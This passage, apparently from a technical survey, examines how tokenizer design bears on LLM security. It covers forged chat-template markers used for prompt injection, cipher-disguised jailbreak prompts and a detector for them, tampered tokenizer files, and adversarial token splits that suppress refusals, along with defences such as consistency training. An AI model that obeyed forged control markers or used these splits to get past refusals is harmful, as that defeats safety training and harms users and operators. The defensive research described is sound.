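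Special tokens make the simplest boundaries. BPE merges can't cross them, so encoding the segments between them separately gives the same tokens as encoding the whole prompt in one pass. Ghosh and Jyothi used these boundaries in their prompts. They changed the tokens of the user's message, including the instruction and the answer options, but not the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or any special tokens. A check on the user's segment would have rejected every altered prompt in their experiments.

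Some interfaces let the caller write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continues. vLLM's chat interface has an option for this. Often no special token separates the supplied text from the continuation, so the caller controls one token boundary in the answer by choosing where the text stops, possibly in the middle of a word. The service can accept that boundary and treat the two parts as separate segments, or it can use the cover calculation from the byte-level interface, which considers every token that could span the boundary.

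With single-byte tokens, seams make no difference, and a check on the whole gives the same result as a check on the parts.

### When someone else runs the model

A developer who publishes a model's weights has no control over the software used to run them. Whoever runs the model can delete the round-trip check, the output mask or the byte-level interface. Removing these safeguards leaves the BPE vocabulary in place, along with every non-canonical sequence it allows.

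In this situation, a vocabulary keeps its guarantee only if it allows no alternative token sequences for the same string. That excludes most designs that are strictly bijective in theory. For example, a vocabulary might have the prefix-free tokens aa, ab and b, plus a tail token a* that may appear only at the end. Without that rule, the string aa can be written as either "aa" or "a*", "a*". Two-byte blocks with single-byte tails have the same flaw, and so do the models of Zheng, Li and colleagues that keep unused BPE entries.

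When nobody can enforce rules about the order of tokens, every sequence is permitted, and the theorem about single bytes applies. The only options left are the 256 single bytes and a numbering of all strings, which doesn't suit left-to-right writing. The vocabulary must also have no special tokens that the decoder drops. UTF8Tokenizer meets this condition because its control characters are ordinary bytes.

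| Who controls the encoder and the checks | What the sender can supply | What ensures one sequence per string |
|---|---|---|
| The service | Text only | Any deterministic encoder |
| The service | Token IDs | A round-trip check on each segment |
| The person running the weights | Anything | A vocabulary of 256 single bytes |

The protection in the last row is narrow. Someone who runs the weights can also bypass the vocabulary by supplying embeddings directly, or retrain the model until its safety training has no effect. A single-byte vocabulary removes one of several attack routes, and it makes sequences much longer.

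## Manipulations that a bijective tokenizer does not stop

A strict bijection pairs each byte string with exactly one token sequence, but it doesn't ensure that similar texts get similar tokens or that the model treats them alike. For example, exchanging the token sequences of the strings "yes" and "no" in any strictly bijective tokenizer preserves both round trips, but a model trained with the original tokenizer then receives the tokens for "no" whenever a user types "yes".

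An attacker can therefore alter the text, imitate a control marker, or choose tokens that the model learned poorly, all without breaking the bijection. Someone with access to the tokenizer's file can also change the mapping.

### Altered text

A typo, a look-alike letter or an invisible character produces a new string, which has its own canonical tokens. The table shows three altered versions of "newest", each encoded first with the toy merge list (plus single-byte tokens for everything the list doesn't cover) and then with single bytes alone. The Cyrillic letter е looks like a Latin e but is D0 B5 in UTF-8. A zero-width space is invisible but takes three bytes, E2 80 8B.

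| Change | BPE | Single bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | new, est | 6E 65 77 65 73 74 |
| Typo ("newist") | new, i, s, t | 6E 65 77 69 73 74 |
| Cyrillic е as the second e | new, D0, B5, s, t | 6E 65 77 D0 B5 73 74 |
| Zero-width space after "new" | new, E2, 80, 8B, est | 6E 65 77 E2 80 8B 65 73 74 |

All eight token sequences pass the round-trip check. The typo removes the whole token "est" in BPE, but changes one token out of six with single bytes.

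The same thing happens with real vocabularies. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") typed without its space. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the result into "gü", "ns", "ay", "ısı", which cuts across both words. With a single-byte tokenizer, the only change is that the space, one of the phrase's thirteen bytes, is missing from the sequence.

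*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect with five families of tokenizers. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Corrupting a tenth of the characters changed six to ten times as many tokens as corrupting a tenth of the words.

#### Whether byte-level models cope better

If broken tokens cause the damage, models that read characters or bytes should lose less performance. Tao and colleagues trained four models to judge how similar two sentences are. One read characters and three read subword tokens. When a tenth of the characters were replaced at random, the character-level model kept 70 percent of its normal score, and the subword models kept 49 to 55 percent of theirs. When a tenth of the words were deleted, all four kept 85 to 90 percent.

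The four models had different origins, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole gap. Altıntaş and colleagues controlled for this by training fourteen language models with the same architecture, data sources and starting parameters but different tokenizers. One used ByT5's byte-level tokenizer. Native speakers of five languages then altered simple questions in ways that occur in practice. The table shows the share of its normal accuracy that each model lost, so lower is better.

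| Alteration | ByT5 | Average of all 14 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 4% | 11% | 4% (ByT5) |
| Spelling and grammar errors, other languages | 6% | 8% | 1% (TokenMonster) |
| Typos, look-alikes and spacing, English | 14% | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) |
| Typos, look-alikes and spacing, other languages | 18% | 21% | 18% (three tied) |
| Optional accents and vowel marks, other languages | 44% | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) |
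| Decorative Unicode letters, English | 53% | 53% | 11% (XGLM) |
| Average over all types | 22% | 24% | 17% (TokenMonster) |

Bytes helped most with English spelling and hardly at all elsewhere. ByT5's model was at a disadvantage because it trained on less text. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text in bytes but 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer. A check with equal amounts of text suggested that the difference affects accuracy on clean questions more than robustness.

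TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer overall, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens learned from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it is robust because it limits how many token sequences a word can have when its capitalization or spacing changes. This consistency is different from bijectivity, because a bijective tokenizer gives each *string* one sequence, while TokenMonster is designed to give a *word* nearly the same sequence wherever it appears.

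XGLM handles decorative letters well because NFKC normalization turns them into plain ones, just as it turns "10²" into "102". This is the most effective protection in the table, and it works by deliberately giving different strings the same tokens, which an exact tokenizer can't do.

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, provide evidence against a general advantage for bytes. They converted two token-based models to bytes in two stages. After the first stage, a model reads bytes but still writes tokens. After the second, it also writes bytes. They tested the models on choosing the right ending for a story from four options, with five kinds of noise, such as dropped characters and random capitals. The score is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains under noise.

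| Version | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with tokens | 59.7 | 68.3 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 55.4 | 53.4 |

The fully byte-level versions did worst. The models group bytes into chunks, and Bao and colleagues found that the models had learned to end a chunk just before each space. Noise that adds or removes spaces therefore disrupts the chunks, much as it disrupts BPE tokens. After further training on noisy text, the Llama version that reads bytes scored 69.9 and the original 68.7, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training. On text with spaces between the letters, however, the original stayed at 46.6 percent accuracy while the version that reads bytes rose from 48.8 to 56.1.

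These models are not strictly bijective on the output side either. Each output unit combines a byte with a mark showing whether a chunk ends there, which makes 512 possible units. A string of n bytes can therefore come from 2ⁿ different output sequences.

Chunking also makes models worse at spelling tasks. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of equal depth on tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. A pure byte model, which processed every byte in every layer, averaged 76.6 percent. Models that did part of their processing on word-sized chunks averaged between 54.9 and 71.5 percent, and the layout closest to recent byte-level models such as Bolmo scored the lowest of these. A subword model averaged 39.7 percent but generated text 3.6 times as fast as the pure byte model. These tasks test spelling rather than robustness to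 noise, but the results show that models described as "byte-level" can have quite different abilities.

Robustness can also come from parts of the model after the tokenizer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps GPT-2's tokenizer but computes each token's input vector from the token's bytes, so tokens with similar spelling start with similar vectors. It compares this design with the usual one on 110 prompts, each with and without a typo. The typos added the same number of tokens in both designs, but the new design's predictions changed less on every overall measure. The test covered only one training run.

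#### Counting characters per token

Attackers sometimes disguise an entire request with a simple cipher or encoding that the model can read but a safety filter can't. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects this by dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flagging the prompt if the ratio is below a threshold. BPE has long tokens only for strings that are frequent in its training data, so disguised text breaks into many short ones. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 per token.

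They tested 19,816 ordinary English prompts against five disguised versions of each.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four disguises | Ordinary prompts flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

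Zychlinski and Kainan don't give a false-positive rate, so the last column is calculated from the others. Each comparison has equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, so an accuracy of 99.6 percent means that the filter wrongly flagged at most 0.8 percent of the ordinary ones. The actual rate is probably close to this maximum. Every comparison uses the same ordinary prompts and the same threshold, and four very different disguises would be unlikely to have identical accuracy unless nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts flagged by mistake. If so, the filter caught almost every prompt in those four disguises and missed roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the reversed ones. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they tested, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

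The filter works less well outside English. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so separating them from disguised text requires a second tokenizer that can recognize the script. For partly disguised prompts, Zychlinski and Kainan propose applying the threshold to a short window that moves through the text. They illustrate this with one example and don't report an error rate.

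The filter also can't detect small alterations. A typo that adds three tokens to the passage above lowers its average from 4.8 to 4.7, still far above the threshold of 2.92. With a single-byte tokenizer, every token is one byte regardless of the text, so the count is uninformative. A service with such a tokenizer would also have to run a BPE tokenizer for the filter.

### Text that spells a control marker

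A chat template separates messages with special tokens. Each usually has a written name, which the developers of open models publish with the template. If a user types that name, or the model reads a web page containing it, the encoder may produce either the special token itself or several ordinary tokens that spell the name. The two sequences look identical on screen, but the model may treat the special token as a real boundary between messages.

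A round-trip check doesn't stop forged markers, because it accepts whatever the encoder produces. If the encoder recognizes markers in user text, the forged marker is canonical, and the check rejects the harmless tokenization of the same text.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) found that the tokenizers of all 256 popular open chat models they examined convert marker text into the real marker by default. A common remedy is an option that makes the tokenizer treat marker text as ordinary text. With this option on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers still converted some marker text, because the option covers only the tokens that a model's files list as special. These lists often omit the markers for tool results and for the model's reasoning. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer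 configurations.

#### Filtering, escaping and separate channels

Yang and colleagues propose a separate channel for control tokens. The control tokens keep their IDs but lose their names, so the message encoder cannot produce them. The template software inserts the IDs directly. The round-trip check on each message then fails, as intended, if a user's message contains a control token, because the token decodes to its name or to nothing, and the message encoder turns neither back into the control token.

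The experiment compared this with three kinds of filter, using five open models. The first column shows how well the models handled harmless tasks about marker text, such as copying a log that contains it. The other two columns show how often a model obeyed a planted instruction that followed a forged marker.

| Treatment of marker text | Harmless tasks solved | Forged user message obeyed | Forged tool result obeyed |
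|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Delete it | 2.2% | 74.6% | 34.0% |
| Replace it with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| Replace its characters with look-alikes | 24.1% | 94.7% | 23.8% |
| Separate channel | 59.9% | 92.8% | 7.4% |

All three filters create collisions. For example, if a filter deletes markers, a text with a marker gets the same tokens as the same text without it. The separate channel keeps the message unchanged, which explains why it does best on the harmless tasks.

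The separate channel did little against forged user messages. The planted instruction worked 62.4 percent of the time with no marker and 92.8 percent of the time when ordinary tokens spelled the marker, so the real control token added only about seven points. In one test, the separate channel raised obedience to forged system messages from 46.9 to 68.0 percent, because the planted text now stayed inside the user's message, which the model was answering.

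Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect. They forged markers inside tool results and compared two versions with identical bytes, one with real control tokens and one with ordinary tokens. To control for length, they split other words in the first version until both had the same number of tokens. Ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four models. For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points, because the model could detect the forged message from its text while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the difference grew to 50 points.

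The different settings probably account for much of this disagreement. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, the models were not told to distrust user text and already obeyed most planted instructions, so the control token could do little to increase compliance. When the system message said to treat the user's text as data, the separate channel cut the success of forged user messages from 98.3 to 50.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0 to 23.3 percent on Ministral-3-8B. It did not produce a similar drop on GPT-OSS-20B, which obeyed nearly every planted instruction with or without it.

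No tokenizer can remove the part of the attack that depends on how the text reads. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) shows that current models, including closed ones, also infer who is speaking from writing style and imitation markers. The paper proposes a defense in which a simple classifier uses the model's hidden states to estimate which speaker the model attributes each passage to, and raises an alarm if the model attributes part of a tool result to the user. In the paper's tests, the classifier separated clean conversations from manipulated ones almost perfectly.

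#### Control bytes in an all-byte vocabulary

UTF8Tokenizer has no separate channel for its control tokens, which are bytes that user text may also contain. Moryossef and colleagues leave escaping these bytes to the application and advise against adding new token IDs.

Escaping replaces each dangerous byte with a harmless sequence that software can later convert back. One possible scheme uses byte 10 (hexadecimal), which UTF8Tokenizer leaves unassigned and which originally meant "interpret the following characters differently". The software replaces each control byte in user text, except tabs, line breaks and similar whitespace, with byte 10 followed by the original byte plus 40 (also hexadecimal).

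| Byte in the user's text | Escaped form |
|---|---|
| 03 (end of text) | 10 43 |
| 1A (start of a tool call) | 10 5A |
| 10 (the escape byte itself) | 10 50 |

To restore the original, the software removes each 10 and subtracts 40 from the byte after it. Unlike the filters above, this scheme never turns two different texts into the same one. But some byte sequences, such as 10 followed by a space, are not the escaped form of any text, so the scheme is strictly bijective only if the service rejects them.

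The thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 could also serve as control tokens. This keeps the vocabulary at 256 entries, and no user message can contain a control token if the service accepts only valid UTF-8 from users. Moryossef and colleagues mention a byte-level model that uses such bytes, and warn that software must remove them before converting the output to text.

Control bytes are also invisible on screen. Moryossef and colleagues recommend displaying them as Unicode control pictures, which are visible symbols that stand for control characters, while leaving the stored bytes unchanged. But a user can type these symbols too. The symbol for byte 03, for example, is a character stored as the bytes E2 90 83. An investigator therefore has to check the stored bytes to tell whether a message contained a real control byte.

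### Tokens the model learned poorly

A token sequence can be canonical, spell its text exactly and still confuse the model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied tokens that contain part of a character. Such a token makes sense only next to one with the missing bytes, and in training it appears with few different neighbors. They paired incomplete tokens that fit together to form text in mixed writing systems, so the model had probably never seen those pairs.

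In one example, the encoder splits "サーミ能" into two tokens. The first ends with the bytes E3 83 and the second begins with 9F, which together encode ミ. Only pairs that were left unchanged by decoding and re-encoding were kept, so every pair is canonical.

Each model was asked to repeat the phrase, and it failed only if it got the phrase wrong with all three prompts. For comparison, the models were also tested on pairs of complete tokens that they had learned about as well as the tokens in the original phrases. They were then given the original phrases in different tokens, with the divided character encoded by itself.

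| Model | Failures, incomplete tokens | Failures, complete tokens | Failures, same phrases in different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 79% | 26% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Command-R | 56% | 9% | 57% |

The last column is the strongest evidence that the tokens, rather than the strange phrases, cause the failures. Four of the five models repeated the phrases more reliably when given the alternative sequences, even though these are longer and the encoder never produces them. Command-R is the exception. Jang and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary, about twice as large as the others', may have affected how it learned these tokens, but they did not test this.

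Here a canonical-only rule hurts the model's performance, because it allows the sequences the model fails on and rejects alternatives that work. A designer can avoid this by changing the encoder so that merges never join part of one character to another character. Every string would still have one canonical sequence, but the troublesome pairs would no longer be canonical. A model trained with that encoder from the start would never receive them as input.

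Jang and colleagues deliberately used only incomplete tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary. Tokens that hardly occur in the training data are a separate problem, and earlier research had found that they can trigger nonsensical output. Strictly bijective vocabularies with long tokens would have many of these, such as the rare triples that a prefix-free vocabulary includes alongside "the", or two-byte blocks that valid text can't contain.

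Single bytes largely avoid the problem because most of the 256 tokens are very common, but Moryossef and colleagues point out that some are not. Training text contains none of the byte values that are invalid in UTF-8, and few instances of F1, F2 and F4, which begin rarely used four-byte characters. A service that accepts only valid UTF-8 text keeps the invalid bytes out of its prompts, but not F1, F2 and F4.

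### An altered tokenizer file

All the guarantees so far assume that each ID stands for the same token in the encoder, the decoder and the model. This usually depends on a plain text file that lists the tokens with their IDs. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes what can happen if someone gains permission to edit that file. The model's weights stay the same, so it still processes each ID as it did in training, but the software around it now maps the altered IDs to different words.

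In the example, the tokenizer for a version of BERT assigns ID 9772 to "deny" and 3499 to "allow". If an altered file gives both words the ID 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as "allow all unauthorized users". A change can also affect only the decoder, so the model correctly answers "deny" but the user sees "allow".

NVIDIA writes that a tokenizer should be a bijection and that common software doesn't enforce this. It means a bijection between vocabulary entries and their IDs, which is a much weaker condition than a bijection between strings and token sequences. Ordinary BPE vocabularies satisfy the weaker condition. Enforcing it would catch the example, because two words share an ID and no word has the ID 9772.

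A round-trip test would not catch a vocabulary file in which "deny" and "allow" have exchanged IDs. Each word still has its own ID, and the encoder and decoder use the same altered file, so "deny" encodes to 3499 and 3499 decodes to "deny". The test would also miss changes to the order of a BPE merge list, since any order gives a tokenizer that reproduces its input exactly, although the model may then receive splits that were not in its training data.

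To detect such changes, the operator must compare the file with something outside it. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file does. The operator records the hash of the trusted version and checks the file against it whenever the software loads the tokenizer. NVIDIA recommends strict version control, audits, and checks at run time as well as on stored files, because an attacker may replace the file shortly before loading or direct the software to a different copy. The operator can also encode a fixed set of sentences and compare the token IDs with a stored list. This tests the running tokenizer but covers only the tokens in those sentences.

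Logs should include token IDs as well as text. In the example, a log of the text alone would show that the user typed "deny" but not why the model did the opposite. With the IDs, an investigator can decode 3499 using a trusted copy of the tokenizer and find "allow".

UTF8Tokenizer has no vocabulary file or merge list to alter, but an attacker who can change the program can still insert a substitution before or after encoding. The operator therefore has to verify the code, just as they would verify a vocabulary file.

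## Training for robustness instead of enforcing uniqueness

Enforcing a unique tokenization removes the sender's choice of token sequence. A developer can instead allow any sequence and train the model until the choice makes little difference, so that "nest" leads to the same answer whether it is split as "n", "est" or as "ne", "s", "t". The method is older than chatbots and was originally meant to improve translation.

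### From translation to language models

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, pointed out that a translation model treats different token sequences for "Hello World" as completely different inputs. Kudo's method draws a new random split of each sentence every time the model trains on it, using the Unigram tokenizer's probabilities. This raised BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale, by one to two points for most language pairs. The gains were larger on text unlike the training data, such as patents, where an English–German model improved from 15.6 to 25.8.

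BPE has no probabilities to sample from, so *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) makes the merging random. At each step, the encoder ignores each available merge with a small probability, usually 0.1. It then performs the remaining merge that is earliest in the merge list, or stops if none remains. With the toy merge list, this can produce all four token sequences for "nest".

| Sequence | What has to happen | Probability |
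|---|---|---|
| n est | Keep e + s, then keep es + t | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| n es t | Keep e + s, then ignore es + t | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| ne s t | Ignore e + s, keep n + e | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| n e s t | Ignore both e + s and n + e | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

After training, the encoder goes back to ordinary BPE. On four large training sets, the method improved scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points on clean text and by 1.6 to 2.3 points on text with artificial misspellings, even though the training data had no added misspellings. Training on varied tokens apparently helped the models handle altered text as well.

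With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, varying the tokenization of only the English input raised the translation score from 34.4 to 34.8, but varying the French output as well lowered it to 33.7. With small training sets, varying both sides worked best.

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models to teach them how words are spelled. The method starts from the canonical sequence, repeatedly picks a token at random and, where possible, splits it into two shorter tokens from the vocabulary. It needs no merge list, so it works with any tokenizer. A 50-million-parameter model trained this way from the start could then learn to identify which of four words has the most n's with nearly perfect accuracy, while the same model trained with ordinary tokenization could not.

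### Accuracy under random and adversarial splits

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues tested whether such training also protects a model from unfamiliar token sequences. In their main experiment, they further trained (fine-tuned) the finished Llama-3.2-1B model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words.

They found two weaknesses in StochasTok. It produces some splits much more often than others, and it can't produce some at all. The tokens "re", "vol" and "ution" spell "revolution", but StochasTok can't produce this split because it cuts tokens in two and neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Its splits keep all boundaries between canonical tokens, as do the random splits in *Broken Tokens?*.

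Steger and colleagues therefore designed two alternatives. StochasTok-uni samples uniformly from all the ways to cut a token into a given number of pieces. Uniform-k samples uniformly from all token sequences for the whole text at a given distance from the canonical one, including those that move token boundaries. The table shows accuracy after training with about one split for every ten tokens.

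| Tokenization in training | Canonical questions | Randomly tokenized questions |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok-uni | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Uniform-k | 93.8% | 89.0% |

With five splits for every ten tokens, the loss from random tokenization shrank to 0.6 points or less under all three schemes.

Token sequences chosen by an adversary do more damage than random ones. When a search program looked for the token sequence most likely to produce a wrong answer, the canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94 to 6.1 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model trained with Uniform-k still scored 69.6 percent.

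A further test measured the two improvements separately. When the search could range more widely, models did better if their training scheme could produce more of the possible sequences. Choosing more evenly among the same sequences made no significant difference. Coverage therefore seems to matter most, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so no training run can cover them all.

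Examples with split tokens in the prompt improved robustness even without changing the model's parameters. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five solved questions before the one it had to answer. Under attack, it scored 18.8 percent when the examples were tokenized canonically and 50.4 percent when StochasTok had split their tokens.

#### The cost on ordinary text

Fine-tuning on varied tokens barely lowered accuracy on these questions, but using them from the start of training lowered it more. The next table compares two 50-million-parameter models, one trained on canonical text and one with StochasTok at five splits for every ten tokens.

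| Measure | Canonical training | StochasTok training |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, canonical text | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| Perplexity, randomly split text | 474.7 | 30.3 |
| Accuracy on TokSuite, canonical | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy on TokSuite, randomly split | 29.7% | 35.4% |

On four standard benchmarks with canonical text, the StochasTok model scored 2 to 5 points lower.

Steger and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the output of a one-layer transformer can change when k tokens change. The bound grows with the square root of k. The bound applies to canonically trained models too, so it doesn't explain why varied training helps. The proof also assumes that tokens are replaced in place, whereas a real split lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token.

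All of these tests used English. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on English questions tokenized in many ways and found that robustness also improved in other languages, most of all when the training sequences were diverse.

### What a single split does

Accuracy on word games is weak evidence of whether a model will still refuse a harmful request. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied this question in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They started with the smallest possible change, splitting one token at a time in twenty sentences. They tried every split the vocabulary allowed and measured how the probability of a fixed continuation changed in the base model OLMo-2-7B.

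Most of the 526 splits had little effect on the probability of the continuation. The median split made it about 10 percent less probable, and 39 percent of the splits made it more probable. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the continuation about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that did harm, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total harm.

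They then made twenty successive token splits in each of sixteen sentences, repeating this along fifty random paths per sentence. In every sentence, the harm grew with the number of splits, but the rate differed greatly between sentences. A rise common to all sentences accounted for 36 percent of the variation, differences between sentences for 43 percent, and the choice of tokens to split for 21 percent. Later splits did more harm than earlier ones in nine sentences and less in four. A developer therefore can't make a short list of dangerous splits and train only on those.

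### Why only the prompt should vary

A training program can vary the tokens of the prompt, the answer, or both. Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about the difference.

The first is about varying the tokens that the model has to predict. Let q(t|x) be the probability that the encoder returns the sequence t for the string x, and let P be the model. Each token sequence decodes to a single string, so P(t) = P(x) · P(t|x). Taking negative logarithms and averaging over strings and their random encodings gives

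average token loss = average string loss + H(q) + KL(q ‖ P).

H(q) is the encoder's entropy, the average uncertainty about which sequence it will return for a given string. The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over these sequences and the model's, and it is never negative. Even a perfect model's loss is therefore higher by H(q) than the loss from the text alone. With a canonical encoder, H(q) is zero.

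The four probabilities for "nest" have an entropy of 0.81 × log₂(1/0.81) + 2 × 0.09 × log₂(1/0.09) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) = 0.94 bits. A model that assigns probability 1 to "nest" as the next word still loses 0.94 bits on average, because it can't predict which sequence the encoder will draw.

The second proposition covers training in which only the prompt's split varies and the answer's split stays canonical. The encoder draws the prompt's split from the prompt's text alone, so the split contains no extra information about the answer. The lowest possible loss is therefore the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt's text, as in ordinary training.

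Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, "nest" and "west". Under BPE-dropout, the sequences for "west" have an entropy of 0.89 bits, so the average for the two words is 0.91.

| What varies | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| Only the prompt | 1 bit |
| Only the answer | 1 + 0.91 = 1.91 bits |

This fits the older results. The French output in the BPE-dropout experiment and the training text in the StochasTok comparison were both prediction targets, and varying their tokenization made the models worse on ordinary text.

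A model that learns to predict random token splits will also generate them. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok on both prompts and answers, at increasing rates of splitting. They measured how often attacks using altered token sequences produced unsafe answers, and how much of the model's output was non-canonical.

| Splitting rate | Attack success | Non-canonical output tokens |
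|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.415 | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.205 | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 0.115 | 83.7% |
| 5.5 | 0.045 | 42.2% |

The model became much more robust, but it also produced non-canonical output, which causes billing differences and retokenization drift. When only the prompts varied, less than 0.1 percent of output tokens were non-canonical.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Wolf and colleagues' method, consistency training, starts with two copies of a model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed and receives each prompt in canonical tokens. The other, the student, receives the same prompt in canonical tokens and in eight random token sequences, which are 3.6 times as long on average. Training reduces the difference between the student's behavior and the reference's.

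If d₀ is the difference for the canonical sequence, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences among the eight others, the loss is (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3. The d₀ term keeps the model's normal behavior roughly unchanged. Using only the two worst sequences saves computation and had no detectable effect on robustness.

The difference can be computed on outputs or on hidden states. The output version compares the two copies' next-token probabilities along an answer the reference wrote. The hidden-state version compares their states in every layer at the last token of the prompt, and needs no answer. Neither version requires anyone to write refusals, because the reference already refuses harmful requests written in canonical tokens.

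The training runs used 5,600 prompts, 28 percent of them harmful. In the test, a search program looked for token sequences that would get each model to comply with 200 other harmful requests, and a classifier judged the answers. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token.

| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.065 |
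| Same method, canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.102 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 0.020 | 0.235 |
| Consistency of outputs | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| Consistency of hidden states | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| Consistency of outputs, harmless prompts only | 0.315 | 0.045 |

Training for output consistency lowered attack success from 40% of the 200 requests to 2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts worked equally well against the attack, but in this run it made the model refuse many more safe prompts. In two repeat runs, the refusal rates on safe prompts were only 9.2% and 11.0%.

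Training on harmless prompts alone left attack success at 0.315, so a model can evidently learn to read unfamiliar tokens without learning to refuse harmful requests written in them. Attack success also depended on how finely the text was split, and was 0.165 when sequences were only 1.28 times as long as the canonical ones.

Training on more token sequences per prompt can't replace training on more prompts. Training Llama-3.2-3B on an eighth of the prompts raised attack success with randomly sampled answers from 0.022 to 0.060. Adding more token sequences per prompt to make up for the missing prompts raised it further, to 0.206. The second proposition suggests why the extra sequences don't help, since another token sequence for the same prompt contains no new information, but it doesn't explain why they do harm.

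The absolute rates of unsafe answers are probably too high. In a hand check of 56 answers the classifier had labeled unsafe, only 39 complied with a harmful request. A second classifier gave lower rates throughout but also rated every trained model safer than the original.

### A refusal signal that fails to appear

To find out why the attack works, Wolf and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. One probe separates harmful from harmless prompts just before the model answers. Another sorts harmful prompts into six topics. They trained both on the original model's hidden states for canonical prompts and did not update them afterwards. The table shows the share of 63 harmful prompts that each probe classified correctly.

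| Token sequence | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the attack | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Chosen by the attack | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 0.35. The attack leaves the topic about as recognizable as random splitting does, but it weakens the refusal signal much more. The model still has information about the request's topic but lacks the internal state that normally leads to a refusal.

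An intervention supports this reading. Wolf and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, then added it to the original model's hidden states while the model answered the 80 attacked prompts that had succeeded. The model then refused 79 percent of them, and 5 percent of the answers were unsafe. Adding a random vector of the same size left 92.5 percent unsafe. The part of the model that produces refusals still works, but the attacked prompts don't activate it. Adding the difference vector for every prompt would not be a usable defense, because in an earlier run it also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts.

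The same refusal probe recognized 92.1% of the attacked prompts after output consistency training and 98.4% after hidden-state training. After training on harmless prompts alone, it recognized 33.3%, hardly more than with the original model, even though that training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer states for retokenized and canonical harmful prompts. Reducing the overall distance is not enough if the remaining difference includes the part that matters for refusal.

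### Accuracy lost and transfer to other attacks

The second proposition applies to a perfect model with unlimited data, but real models lost accuracy. The table shows the change, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school math (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
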